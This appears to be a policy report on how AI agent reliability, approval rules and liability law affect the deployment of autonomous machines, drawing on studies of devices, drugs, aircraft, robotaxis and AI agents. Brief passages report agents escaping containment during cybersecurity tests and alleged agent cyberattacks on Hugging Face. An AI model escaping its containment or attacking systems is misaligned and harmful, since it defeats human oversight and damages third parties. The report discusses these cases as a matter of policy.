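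Copies of one agent also tend to make the same mistakes. Running 300 cases 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but if the agent fails on the same cases every time, those results give no more evidence than 300 would. The same problem arises when one agent checks another's work. If each independently misses one error in 100, both will miss one in 10,000, but if they miss the same errors, the second agent catches nothing the first missed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

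Failures on the road also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues found this pattern in 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 when test cars in California left self-driving mode. Waymo's rate of these events seemed to be falling by about 2 percent a month, but once the researchers allowed for clustering, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so developers should retest whatever a new model, prompt or tool might affect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A year-long trial of Opus 4.5 would therefore end after Anthropic had replaced the model.

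Evidence about earlier versions still has some value. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and we started with no opinion about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of being good, which is encouraging but not enough to certify an aircraft.

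Test conditions can also differ from real use. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, so Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative. Such test cases are difficult to create for an agent that works with changing websites, databases and people, some of whom may try to trick it. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

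One recommendation is to send every consequential action through a separate check that the agent cannot disable, much as nuclear plants have protection that does not depend on the main software. A simple program can block a refund larger than the price the customer paid, and engineers can test that program thoroughly. It can't check whether a diagnosis is correct, so the approach suits some kinds of work much better than others.

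### Measurements of agent reliability

Most tests of AI agents report the average share of tasks that an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how dependable agents were, separately from that average, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require agents to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In the other, τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated airline customers to book, change or refund flights. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong answer keys.

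Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random with 20 percent probability. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Two agents that both complete 60 percent of tasks on average can therefore get very different scores. An owner can learn to give a person the tasks an agent always fails, but not if the agent fails at random.

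Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though the models became much better at the tasks. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model had low consistency, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded.

Newer models judged their overall chance of success more accurately, so tasks they rated at 80 percent confidence succeeded closer to 80 percent of the time. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse. This is a serious limitation for a hospital or law firm that wants an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person.

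The newest models broke rules much less often. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. Another AI model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

Rabanser and colleagues note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, in response to the objection that capable models will become reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that never makes a mistake is perfectly consistent. They also argue that the standard should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but would be unacceptable for many jobs if nobody did.

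The study does not cover models released since May 2026, which may do better. It is also far too small to show that an agent is safe to leave unattended, because even passing all 26 airline tasks on every attempt would show only that the agent fails on fewer than about 11 percent of such tasks.

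## Statistical studies of approval times and liability law

Economists have measured how approval rules and lawsuits affect new products by comparing makers that faced different rules, mostly in drugs, medical devices and small aircraft. The first maker of a new kind of medical device waited about seven months longer for approval than the second. Liability discouraged new technology in some cases and encouraged it in others, depending on how heavy the liability was and who had to pay.

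### The first device of its kind

Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first maker to enter each new category of medical device with the second. The first spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second.

Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with the delay in FDA approval of unfamiliar medical devices. Makers were unsure which data to collect, and the FDA was unsure how to judge them. Once the agency had published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would be evaluated, later approvals took about 40 percent less time. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that the saving was 6.1 months and that only nine devices had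 such guidance, which is a small basis for the estimate.

Autonomous systems are often the first of their kind, so they are likely to run into the same problem, as AutoHaul and General Motors' Origin did. Stern's result suggests that a regulator can shorten the wait for approval, without lowering its standard, if it specifies early what evidence it wants.

Stern estimated that the extra seven months cost the first maker about 8 percent of the device's lifetime revenue. Financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 percent less common among first entrants than among later ones. This may be because small firms prefer to let richer ones go first, but it may also be because inventing a new kind of device costs more than copying one. Approval data don't include devices whose makers gave up before approval.

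According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that slow device approval reduces innovation in Europe rested largely on companies' own reports until 2026. The paper describes a new economic model of the problem. A patent's term runs from the filing date, so a longer assessment uses up more of the protected years. The model predicts that three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 percent. This calculated figure depends on the model's assumptions.

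Clinical trials can take longer than the review that follows them. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, examined 27 devices that the FDA approved under priority review between January 2006 and August 2013. The main trial took a median of three years. A faster review would not shorten the trials, which test whether the device works.

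### The drug lag

In 1962 Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. New drugs then came out less than half as often. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman attributed the decline to the new requirement. The same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs had reached British patients first. This gap became known as the drug lag.

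Peltzman compared the years before and after 1962, and some of the changes he attributes to the law may have had other causes. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had just made drug companies more cautious in many countries. Wardell's comparison partly addresses this problem, because British companies had lived through the same scandal. But arrival dates don't show whether patients were better off, and some of the missing drugs may have been ineffective drugs that Congress meant to keep out.

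A later reform is a better test of approval lag. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Reviews became faster, while companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. These figures are rough because the researchers converted the drugs' economic value into years of life. Still, the estimates suggest that part of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers and did not protect patients.

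### Looser rules, and approval as a source of trust

The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device from its strictest regulatory class to a moderate one. The economist Parker Rogers compared device types the agency had moved, such as spinal implants and contact lenses, with types it had not (Cato Institute, 2023). Among the moved types, patenting rose by about 50 percent, more firms entered the market, and the price of procedures using the devices fell by about 40 percent. Rogers also found that the threat of lawsuits discouraged innovation less than FDA regulation did.

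This is good evidence that strict testing can hold back products. But the FDA relaxes its rules mainly for devices that doctors already understand, and a new autonomous machine has no track record. Looser rules can also do harm. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) cites research by Nistor and Tucker, who found that patients suffered more adverse events after the FDA allowed outside parties to certify devices.

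Strict approval can also help a product sell. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing before sale. They studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a heart artery open. In their model, doctors don't know how good a new stent is and learn over time. They estimated that without the information from testing, the risk would severely limit doctors' use of new stents. They also estimated that American rules were close to the best level for buyers and sellers combined, and that Europe could gain 20 percent from more testing before sale.

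In their LSE Business Review article, they warn against extrapolating from stents to broader policy. The result also depends on tests that give buyers useful information. The early mammography software received FDA approval and was widely used, but it did not find more cancer.

### Liability and research spending

Firms facing heavier liability may abandon a risky product or spend more on making it safer. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compares liability costs with research spending among large American manufacturers in the 1980s to measure the balance between these responses. Higher liability costs were associated with more research spending where those costs were low or moderate, and with less where they were very high. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent.

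Firms that launch many new products may attract more lawsuits, which could produce part of the same pattern. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi accepts that causality is hard to establish, but he stresses the harm at high levels of liability and argues that courts are harsher on novel risks than on familiar ones. Galasso and Luo instead cite the 1993 results as evidence against the idea that liability chills innovation. The data fit both readings because the effect changes sign with the level of liability.

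Some experimental evidence supports Viscusi's view of the courts. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes his finding that judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. That bias would be a serious problem for autonomous machines, whose failures are bound to be unfamiliar.

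### What doctors buy when states cap damages

Malpractice law affects device makers through their customers. Many American states have capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016) compared patents for medical instruments across states and years from 1985 to 2005. Caps reduced patenting by about 14 percent, so lighter liability was associated with less innovation.

In their model, this happens because a doctor values a treatment at its benefit to the patient, minus the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the doctor's loss if it happens. The numbers below are invented.

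| Treatment | Benefit | Chance of a bad outcome | Value if a bad outcome costs the doctor 200 | Value if it costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 100 | 10% | 80 | 96 |
| Riskier new device | 105 | 15% | 75 | 99 |
| Safer new device | 97 | 5% | 87 | 95 |

Doctors buy safer devices when they face heavy liability and riskier ones when liability is capped. A cap therefore helps inventors of riskier devices and hurts inventors of safer ones, and its total effect depends on which kind doctors were buying. The 14 percent fall suggests that many had been buying safer devices to protect themselves from liability.

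The details fit this explanation. The fall was largest in fields where patients sue often, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change. Caps had no clear effect on the best or worst medical patents, as judged by citations from later patents.

Patents don't measure how often doctors use a technology, but caps also changed which treatments doctors used. Galasso and Luo cite Avraham and Schanzenbach's study of heart patients. After a state imposed caps, the share who had angioplasty, which opens an artery with a balloon, fell by about two percentage points. The share who had bypass surgery, which is more invasive, rose by about half a point.

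Heavy malpractice liability might speed the adoption of software that double-checks a radiologist, because such software resembles the safer device in the table. The same reasoning does not apply to a program that replaces the radiologist, since it leaves no radiologist to protect.

### The suppliers who left

Liability did the most damage where it fell on firms with little to gain from the product. Until the late 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold plastics and silicone to makers of medical implants, who were responsible for testing the finished devices. Then jaw implants made by Vitek failed in many patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and could afford to pay.

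Implants were a tiny part of the chemical companies' sales, so many stopped supplying implant makers of every kind. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, the main products in the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices.

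Patients' fear of implants could have caused a similar fall, so the researchers also compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced the same demand but could buy from other suppliers. American firms' patenting still fell significantly. DuPont's own patenting did not fall.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later, but never rose above its normal level to make up for the missing years, so the lost devices seem to be gone for good. Galasso and Luo put the cost at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from avoided injuries.

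They expect that the same could happen in AI and robotics, where many inventors are start-ups that would go bankrupt if they had to pay large claims. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to a surgical-robot start-up would be in much the same position as DuPont.

### Lawsuits against the makers

When patients sue the maker itself, the effect is narrower. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product in the same category. Rival firms in that category also slowed, though by less. Other categories were unaffected, patenting continued, and new product applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

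One reason for the pause is that a redesign can look like an admission that the old version was defective, so lawyers advise caution while a case is open. Devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. But the sample consists of leading firms, so it can't show how seven years of litigation would affect a start-up.

Lawsuits also depend on regulation. For some device types, the FDA kept injury reports in an unpublished database, and patients sued less often over those devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices with the FDA's strictest approval were protected from many claims under state law, and lawsuits over them fell. Makers that go through slow approval may therefore get some protection from liability. If the FDA put highly autonomous surgical robots in its strictest class, their makers would have the longest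 route to market but might face fewer lawsuits.

### Small aircraft after 1994

American manufacturers' shipments of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers could be sued over crashes of aircraft they had sold decades earlier, many of which were still flying. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new aircraft by 90 percent. Manufacturers estimated their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft built, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*.

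The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended makers' product liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old, but did not cap damages for newer ones. Aircraft shipments rose to 2,816 by 2000, and the makers' trade association said research spending had increased by 150 percent in five years, according to the aviation journalist Warwick.

*General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, credited the recovery in manufacturing mostly to the act, but also to a strong economy and the popularity of shared ownership. The comparison has no control group, and shipments in 2000 were still under a sixth of the 1978 figure. Either liability was not the main cause of the collapse, or removing part of that liability could not reverse the decline.

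The 18-year limit provides a sharper test of how owners behave, because an aircraft's design is fixed long before that age and any sudden change in accidents must come from the people who fly and maintain it. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the limit to estimate the effect of liability on accidents. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent when the manufacturer's liability ended. Pilots and owners apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. People who supervise autonomous machines might also take less care if the manufacturer always pays.

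Nelson and Drews found another way in which liability made flying more dangerous. It reduced the supply of new aircraft, and the resulting older fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often. This conflicts with the finding that lawsuits made medical devices safer. Device makers resumed launching products when the lawsuits ended, but aircraft owners kept flying old planes for decades. If liability made robotaxis scarce, it could do similar harm, because passengers would ride with human drivers, who crash more often.

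### From supervised products to autonomous ones

In most of these studies, a person used the product and bore some of the blame for accidents. Malpractice liability encouraged innovation because doctors bought devices that protected them. Once a machine replaces the doctor, more of the liability is likely to fall on the maker and its suppliers, so the implant study is probably the better guide to autonomous systems.

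The studies counted patents, applications, shipments and months of review, and none measured how long a machine waited before it could run unattended. Stern's seven months are in line with the approval lags of AutoHaul (at most 15 months) and of Waymo in San Francisco (at most 17 months). But the average is of little use for forecasting an extreme case like ROBODOC or an outright bar like New York's, and it doesn't show whether a machine was good enough to use.

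There is little direct evidence on AI. Researchers tracked patents, venture funding and approvals of AI medical devices over six years and found no lasting change after the EU announced its AI Act. Their result covers only the reaction to the announcement, and complying with the rules could still be expensive.

On liability, AJMC (2026) cites a randomised study by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in which members of the public were more likely to blame a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality if an AI tool had flagged it. The experiment did not measure whether doctors would respond by following the tool more closely or by refusing to use it.

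Developers can respond to liability too. In the theoretical paper *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) argues that they can design both the medical advice and the records on which courts will later rely. If so, data from lawsuits over older devices, whose makers had less control over the evidence, may be a poor guide to how AI companies will behave.

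## Who agrees to pay for the machine's mistakes

Laws, company promises, verdicts and insurance policies show more directly than the economists' studies how liability affects unattended machines. They suggest that liability alone rarely stops a machine from being deployed. It slows deployment when the developer depends on a company that fears being sued, such as a truck maker or a bank. Where no such company is involved, developers have often gone ahead before anyone settled who would pay.

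### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Under negligence law, people or companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes them pay whether or not they were careless. Product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, is often strict, so the victim has to prove the defect but not carelessness.

Perlo and colleagues ask who would be to blame if a highly autonomous surgical robot removed a healthy organ by mistake. In a negligence case, the patient would have to show that the surgeon, the hospital or the maker had been careless. In a product liability case, the patient would have to show that the robot was defective, which is hard if its behaviour came from training data. If the hospital were strictly liable, it would have to pay without proof of carelessness or a defect, and could then try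 to recover the money from the maker.

Following common practice is not a complete defence against a negligence claim in American courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not providing a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. An AI developer that skips a cheap safety test could therefore be liable even if all its rivals skip it too. The same reasoning could one day speed deployment, if a court decides that a hospital was negligent not to use a machine that outperforms its doctors.

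### Laws that name who pays

Britain largely settled who pays before it had any self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the company responsible for how the car drives the "authorised self-driving entity" and requires it to be in good financial standing.

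A person in the driver's seat, whom the 2024 Act calls the user-in-charge, will be immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding while the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and gives them enough time to do so.

In Britain, the insurer's duty to pay came into force in April 2021, five years before the earliest date the government set for driverless taxi pilots. Settling who pays did not bring the cars sooner, so doubt about liability was probably not what held them back during those years.

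China approved Level 3 cars before it had a general rule on who pays for their crashes. In December 2025 it allowed two models for limited use on certain roads. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that a draft law would make the carmaker responsible for crashes and traffic violations that happen while a Level 3 system is engaged. The rule may be needed before ordinary drivers buy such cars in large numbers. It will probably leave room for disputes about the few seconds around a handover, when the driver and the carmaker can each blame the other.

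### What became of two carmakers' promises

Volvo made the best-known promise to pay. In October 2015 its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. At the time, Volvo planned to provide 100 self-driving cars to customers in Gothenburg by 2017. It scaled the project back, and ten years after the promise it had still not sold a car that could drive itself without supervision, so the promise had cost it nothing.

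Mercedes made a similar commitment for a car that people could buy. In December 2021, German regulators approved its Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The driver could watch a film but had to take over within ten seconds of a request. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while engaged, provided the driver met this duty. Nevada and California allowed a version of Drive Pilot in 2023.

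In Germany, the promise to pay for the system's mistakes made little difference to victims, because the keeper of a car is strictly liable for most injuries it causes and the keeper's insurer pays. It mattered more to drivers, who wanted to know that they would not be blamed for watching a film while the car drove itself.

By early 2025 Drive Pilot could travel at 95 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 Mercedes nevertheless left it out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, reportedly because it was expensive to make and few customers had bought it. Regulatory approval and Mercedes's willingness to pay for the system's mistakes had not been enough to make it sell. The company turned to a Level 2 system that works on many more roads but requires the driver to keep watching. The change also returned most of the liability to the driver, which may have been part of the appeal for Mercedes.

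### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system engaged, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road. He also had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold the system and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the blame on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge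 refused to overturn the verdict.

Keeping a human supervisor therefore only partly protects a maker. Still, the verdict had no visible effect on deployment. Tesla expanded its robotaxi service area in Austin within weeks. The $243 million award was less than the company's average daily revenue, though it might have bankrupted a start-up.

Verdicts of this size could be a large expense even for a very safe car. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had had about three crashes involving a serious or fatal injury in 271.3 million driverless miles. If each had cost $10 million, the total would have been about 11 cents a mile, but at $243 million each it would have been about $2.70, a large part of a typical fare. The higher figure is an extreme case, since juries rarely award so much and Waymo won't have been at fault in every crash.

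Driverless cars also replace many poorly insured drivers with one rich company. California requires private drivers to carry only $30,000 of liability insurance for each person they injure, and few victims can collect much more from an ordinary motorist. If a company's cars crash a fifth as often but each crash costs it ten times as much, its liability cost per mile is twice that of the drivers it replaces. This alone could delay the deployment of a machine that is safer than people, though Waymo's growth suggests it has not done so yet.

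Waymo also avoids the liability disputes that complicate Level 3. It designs the system, runs the service and has no driver to blame, so it is clear whom to sue. American states have let it expand without first settling who pays when a privately owned car drives itself.

### A truck maker's veto

On 1 May 2025 Aurora announced that it had begun hauling freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. Less than three weeks later, as Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports, it put someone back at the request of Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using. Texas law did not require this, and no regulator had asked for it.

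Urmson (2025), Aurora's chief executive, explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that Paccar wanted a person in the seat because of certain prototype parts in the truck. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) notes that he did not elaborate. In a fuller statement in Heavy Duty Trucking, Urmson said Aurora was confident that the observer was unnecessary, citing 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements and more than 6,000 driverless miles on the launch route. Aurora agreed to the observer anyway because Paccar was a long-standing partner.

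Accounts of the observer's role differ. Urmson said the observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, would not operate the truck, and that the software would still pull over by itself if something went wrong. Insurance Journal reports that the observer could intervene if needed. FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver’s seat for driverless hauls* calls the arrangement window dressing. It also notes that the truck in Aurora's launch announcement was a Peterbilt with its logos masked, so somebody may already have been uneasy about linking the brand to the service.

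The engineering reason Paccar gave may have been its real one. But after a fatal crash, the victims' lawyers would almost certainly have sued the truck's manufacturer as well as the software developer, and prototype parts would have looked bad in court. Like the chemical companies that stopped supplying implant makers, Paccar had much to lose and little to gain from a handful of trucks.

Aurora got around Paccar's objection by using another manufacturer. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes trucks that Aurora was rolling out with International in July 2026, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. If those trucks run with empty cabs, Paccar's objection delayed fully unoccupied trucks by about 14 months. That is roughly as long as the regulator could have delayed Rio Tinto's driverless trains, though regulators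 played no part in Aurora's delay.

### American law on AI agents

AI agents act through software, so they can cause harm without a truck maker's cooperation. The first court cases have gone against companies that tried to blame the software. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 Canadian case in which an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent and could therefore be directly liable for discrimination.

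Since January 2026 a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make defendants strictly liable, because they can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one in July on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about the models' safety. If California wins, developers could be liable for what an agent does before they sell it.

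In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products under federal law, so that victims could sue over defects. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. Neither has become law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a later bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. The Lummis bill would probably speed deployment in medicine and law, because hospitals and law firms could not easily pass the cost of a mistake back to developers, who would then have less reason to delay.

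### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Product Liability Directive* (2024/2853) goes much further than American law. It counts software as a product and covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective AI agent will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The maker cannot escape liability to the victim through its terms of service.

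Victims still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, courts must presume a defect once the victim shows that one is likely, and the maker then has to prove otherwise. Courts also presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm. The examples below assume that the victim can show a defect.

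| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Causes an injury to a patient | Yes |
| Erases a family's photographs | Yes |
| Sends a customer's savings to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because only individuals can claim |
| Breaks into another company's servers during a test | No, for the same reason |

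Companies that sell agents built on someone else's model also risk liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm that puts its own brand on an agent counts as the manufacturer. The model's developer can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. If the developer is a small software firm, the company that builds its software into a product can agree not to recover from it the compensation it pays out.

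Makers do not have to pay if they prove that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because testers cannot find the rarest failures in any practical amount of time, so a maker might argue that nobody could have found the one that hurt the victim. It is unclear how courts will treat that argument. The defence also applies only if the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as the maker controlled the product, so a company that can still update its agent can't rely on the state of knowledge at launch.

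The rules will not take effect everywhere on time. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has written it into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, while 12 countries had drafts and five had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. National versions will also differ. For example, Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

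In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win negligence claims over AI, including claims for losses that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. However, the AI Act mostly regulates what companies do before and during deployment, and the fines they pay to regulators do not compensate victims.

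The dispute over liability includes harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for liability rules to recent incidents with agents, some of which happened before commercial release. Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer can defend itself by proving that it never put the agent on the market or into service.

### What insurers will cover

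Insurers can settle in practice questions that the law leaves open, because many companies won't take a large risk without insurance. Insurers' first response to generative AI has been to exclude it from coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has a broader AI exclusion.

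Insurers have good reason to be wary of many customers using the same model. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance in a given year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 of them, give or take 20, and needs roughly $10 million to cover them. If all the firms use one agent that fails everywhere at once, the average cost is the same, but the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. It would have to hold far more money in reserve and would charge higher premiums as a result.

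Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Such a policy covers only part of the risk of using the tool, since a chatbot that was always wrong one time in 20 would not trigger it, but one that got worse might.

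The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up founded to insure AI agents, has written a standard for them called AIUC-1. Outside testers check an agent against it, and insurers can then offer cover to companies whose agents pass. Insurers similarly helped to draft the first city codes for lifts. Such a private standard could make certification necessary in practice for selling agents to large companies, even where no law requires it. It could also bring deployment forward, because cautious buyers would have an insurer to pay for the agents' mistakes. No public record of claims is yet long enough to show whether the tests predict losses.

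### Does unclear liability delay deployment or bring it forward?

Blycha and colleagues argue that making companies strictly liable for their agents, without a practical way to manage and insure that liability, would impede the use of agents. They propose a legal registry of AI systems as the remedy, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Nuclear power is better evidence for their argument. In the 1950s American manufacturers told Congress that they would not risk their companies on reactors without protection from liability. Private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for each plant. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million, and private companies went on to build reactors.

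The cap moved the cost of the worst accidents from the industry to the public, and deployment followed. As Kierans and colleagues point out, a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm. They also claim that strict documentation rules helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. But sales of small American aircraft collapsed even though those aircraft also had detailed certification rules, which is a reason to doubt that documentation is enough.

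Unclear liability can also encourage early deployment, because a company that expects others to bear the cost of its mistakes has less reason to wait. Carmakers sold Level 2 systems in large numbers while telling drivers they were responsible, and no jury found Tesla partly liable for a bystander's death until 2025. AI companies released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people before courts had decided whether such software was legally a product.

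CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that customers of American banks have been giving their login details to agents that the banks have not vetted, often in breach of the banks' terms. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the bank blocks some services that let agents move money, and its executives said that customers could be liable if an agent did something the customer didn't want.

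American law gives the bank some support. It limits what customers lose when a stranger takes money from their account, but generally not when the customer willingly gave that person the login. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a person for this purpose. It is also unsettled who should pay when an agent buys the wrong product. In American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, a JPMorgan executive asks whether it should be the customer, the merchant or the bank.

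The developers of these agents launched them without waiting for an answer, while the bank, which expects to be called first when something goes wrong, restricted them. The same legal doubt has sped up deployment at some companies and delayed it at others. The argument that unclear liability delays deployment is therefore strongest for machines that need a cautious partner, such as Aurora's trucks, and weakest for software that a customer can start using with a password. Most agents so far have been software of this kind, and unclear liability has probably sped up their deployment on balance.

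Some developers now say they want clearer rules. Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A large company might welcome such a framework partly because smaller rivals could not afford to comply with it.

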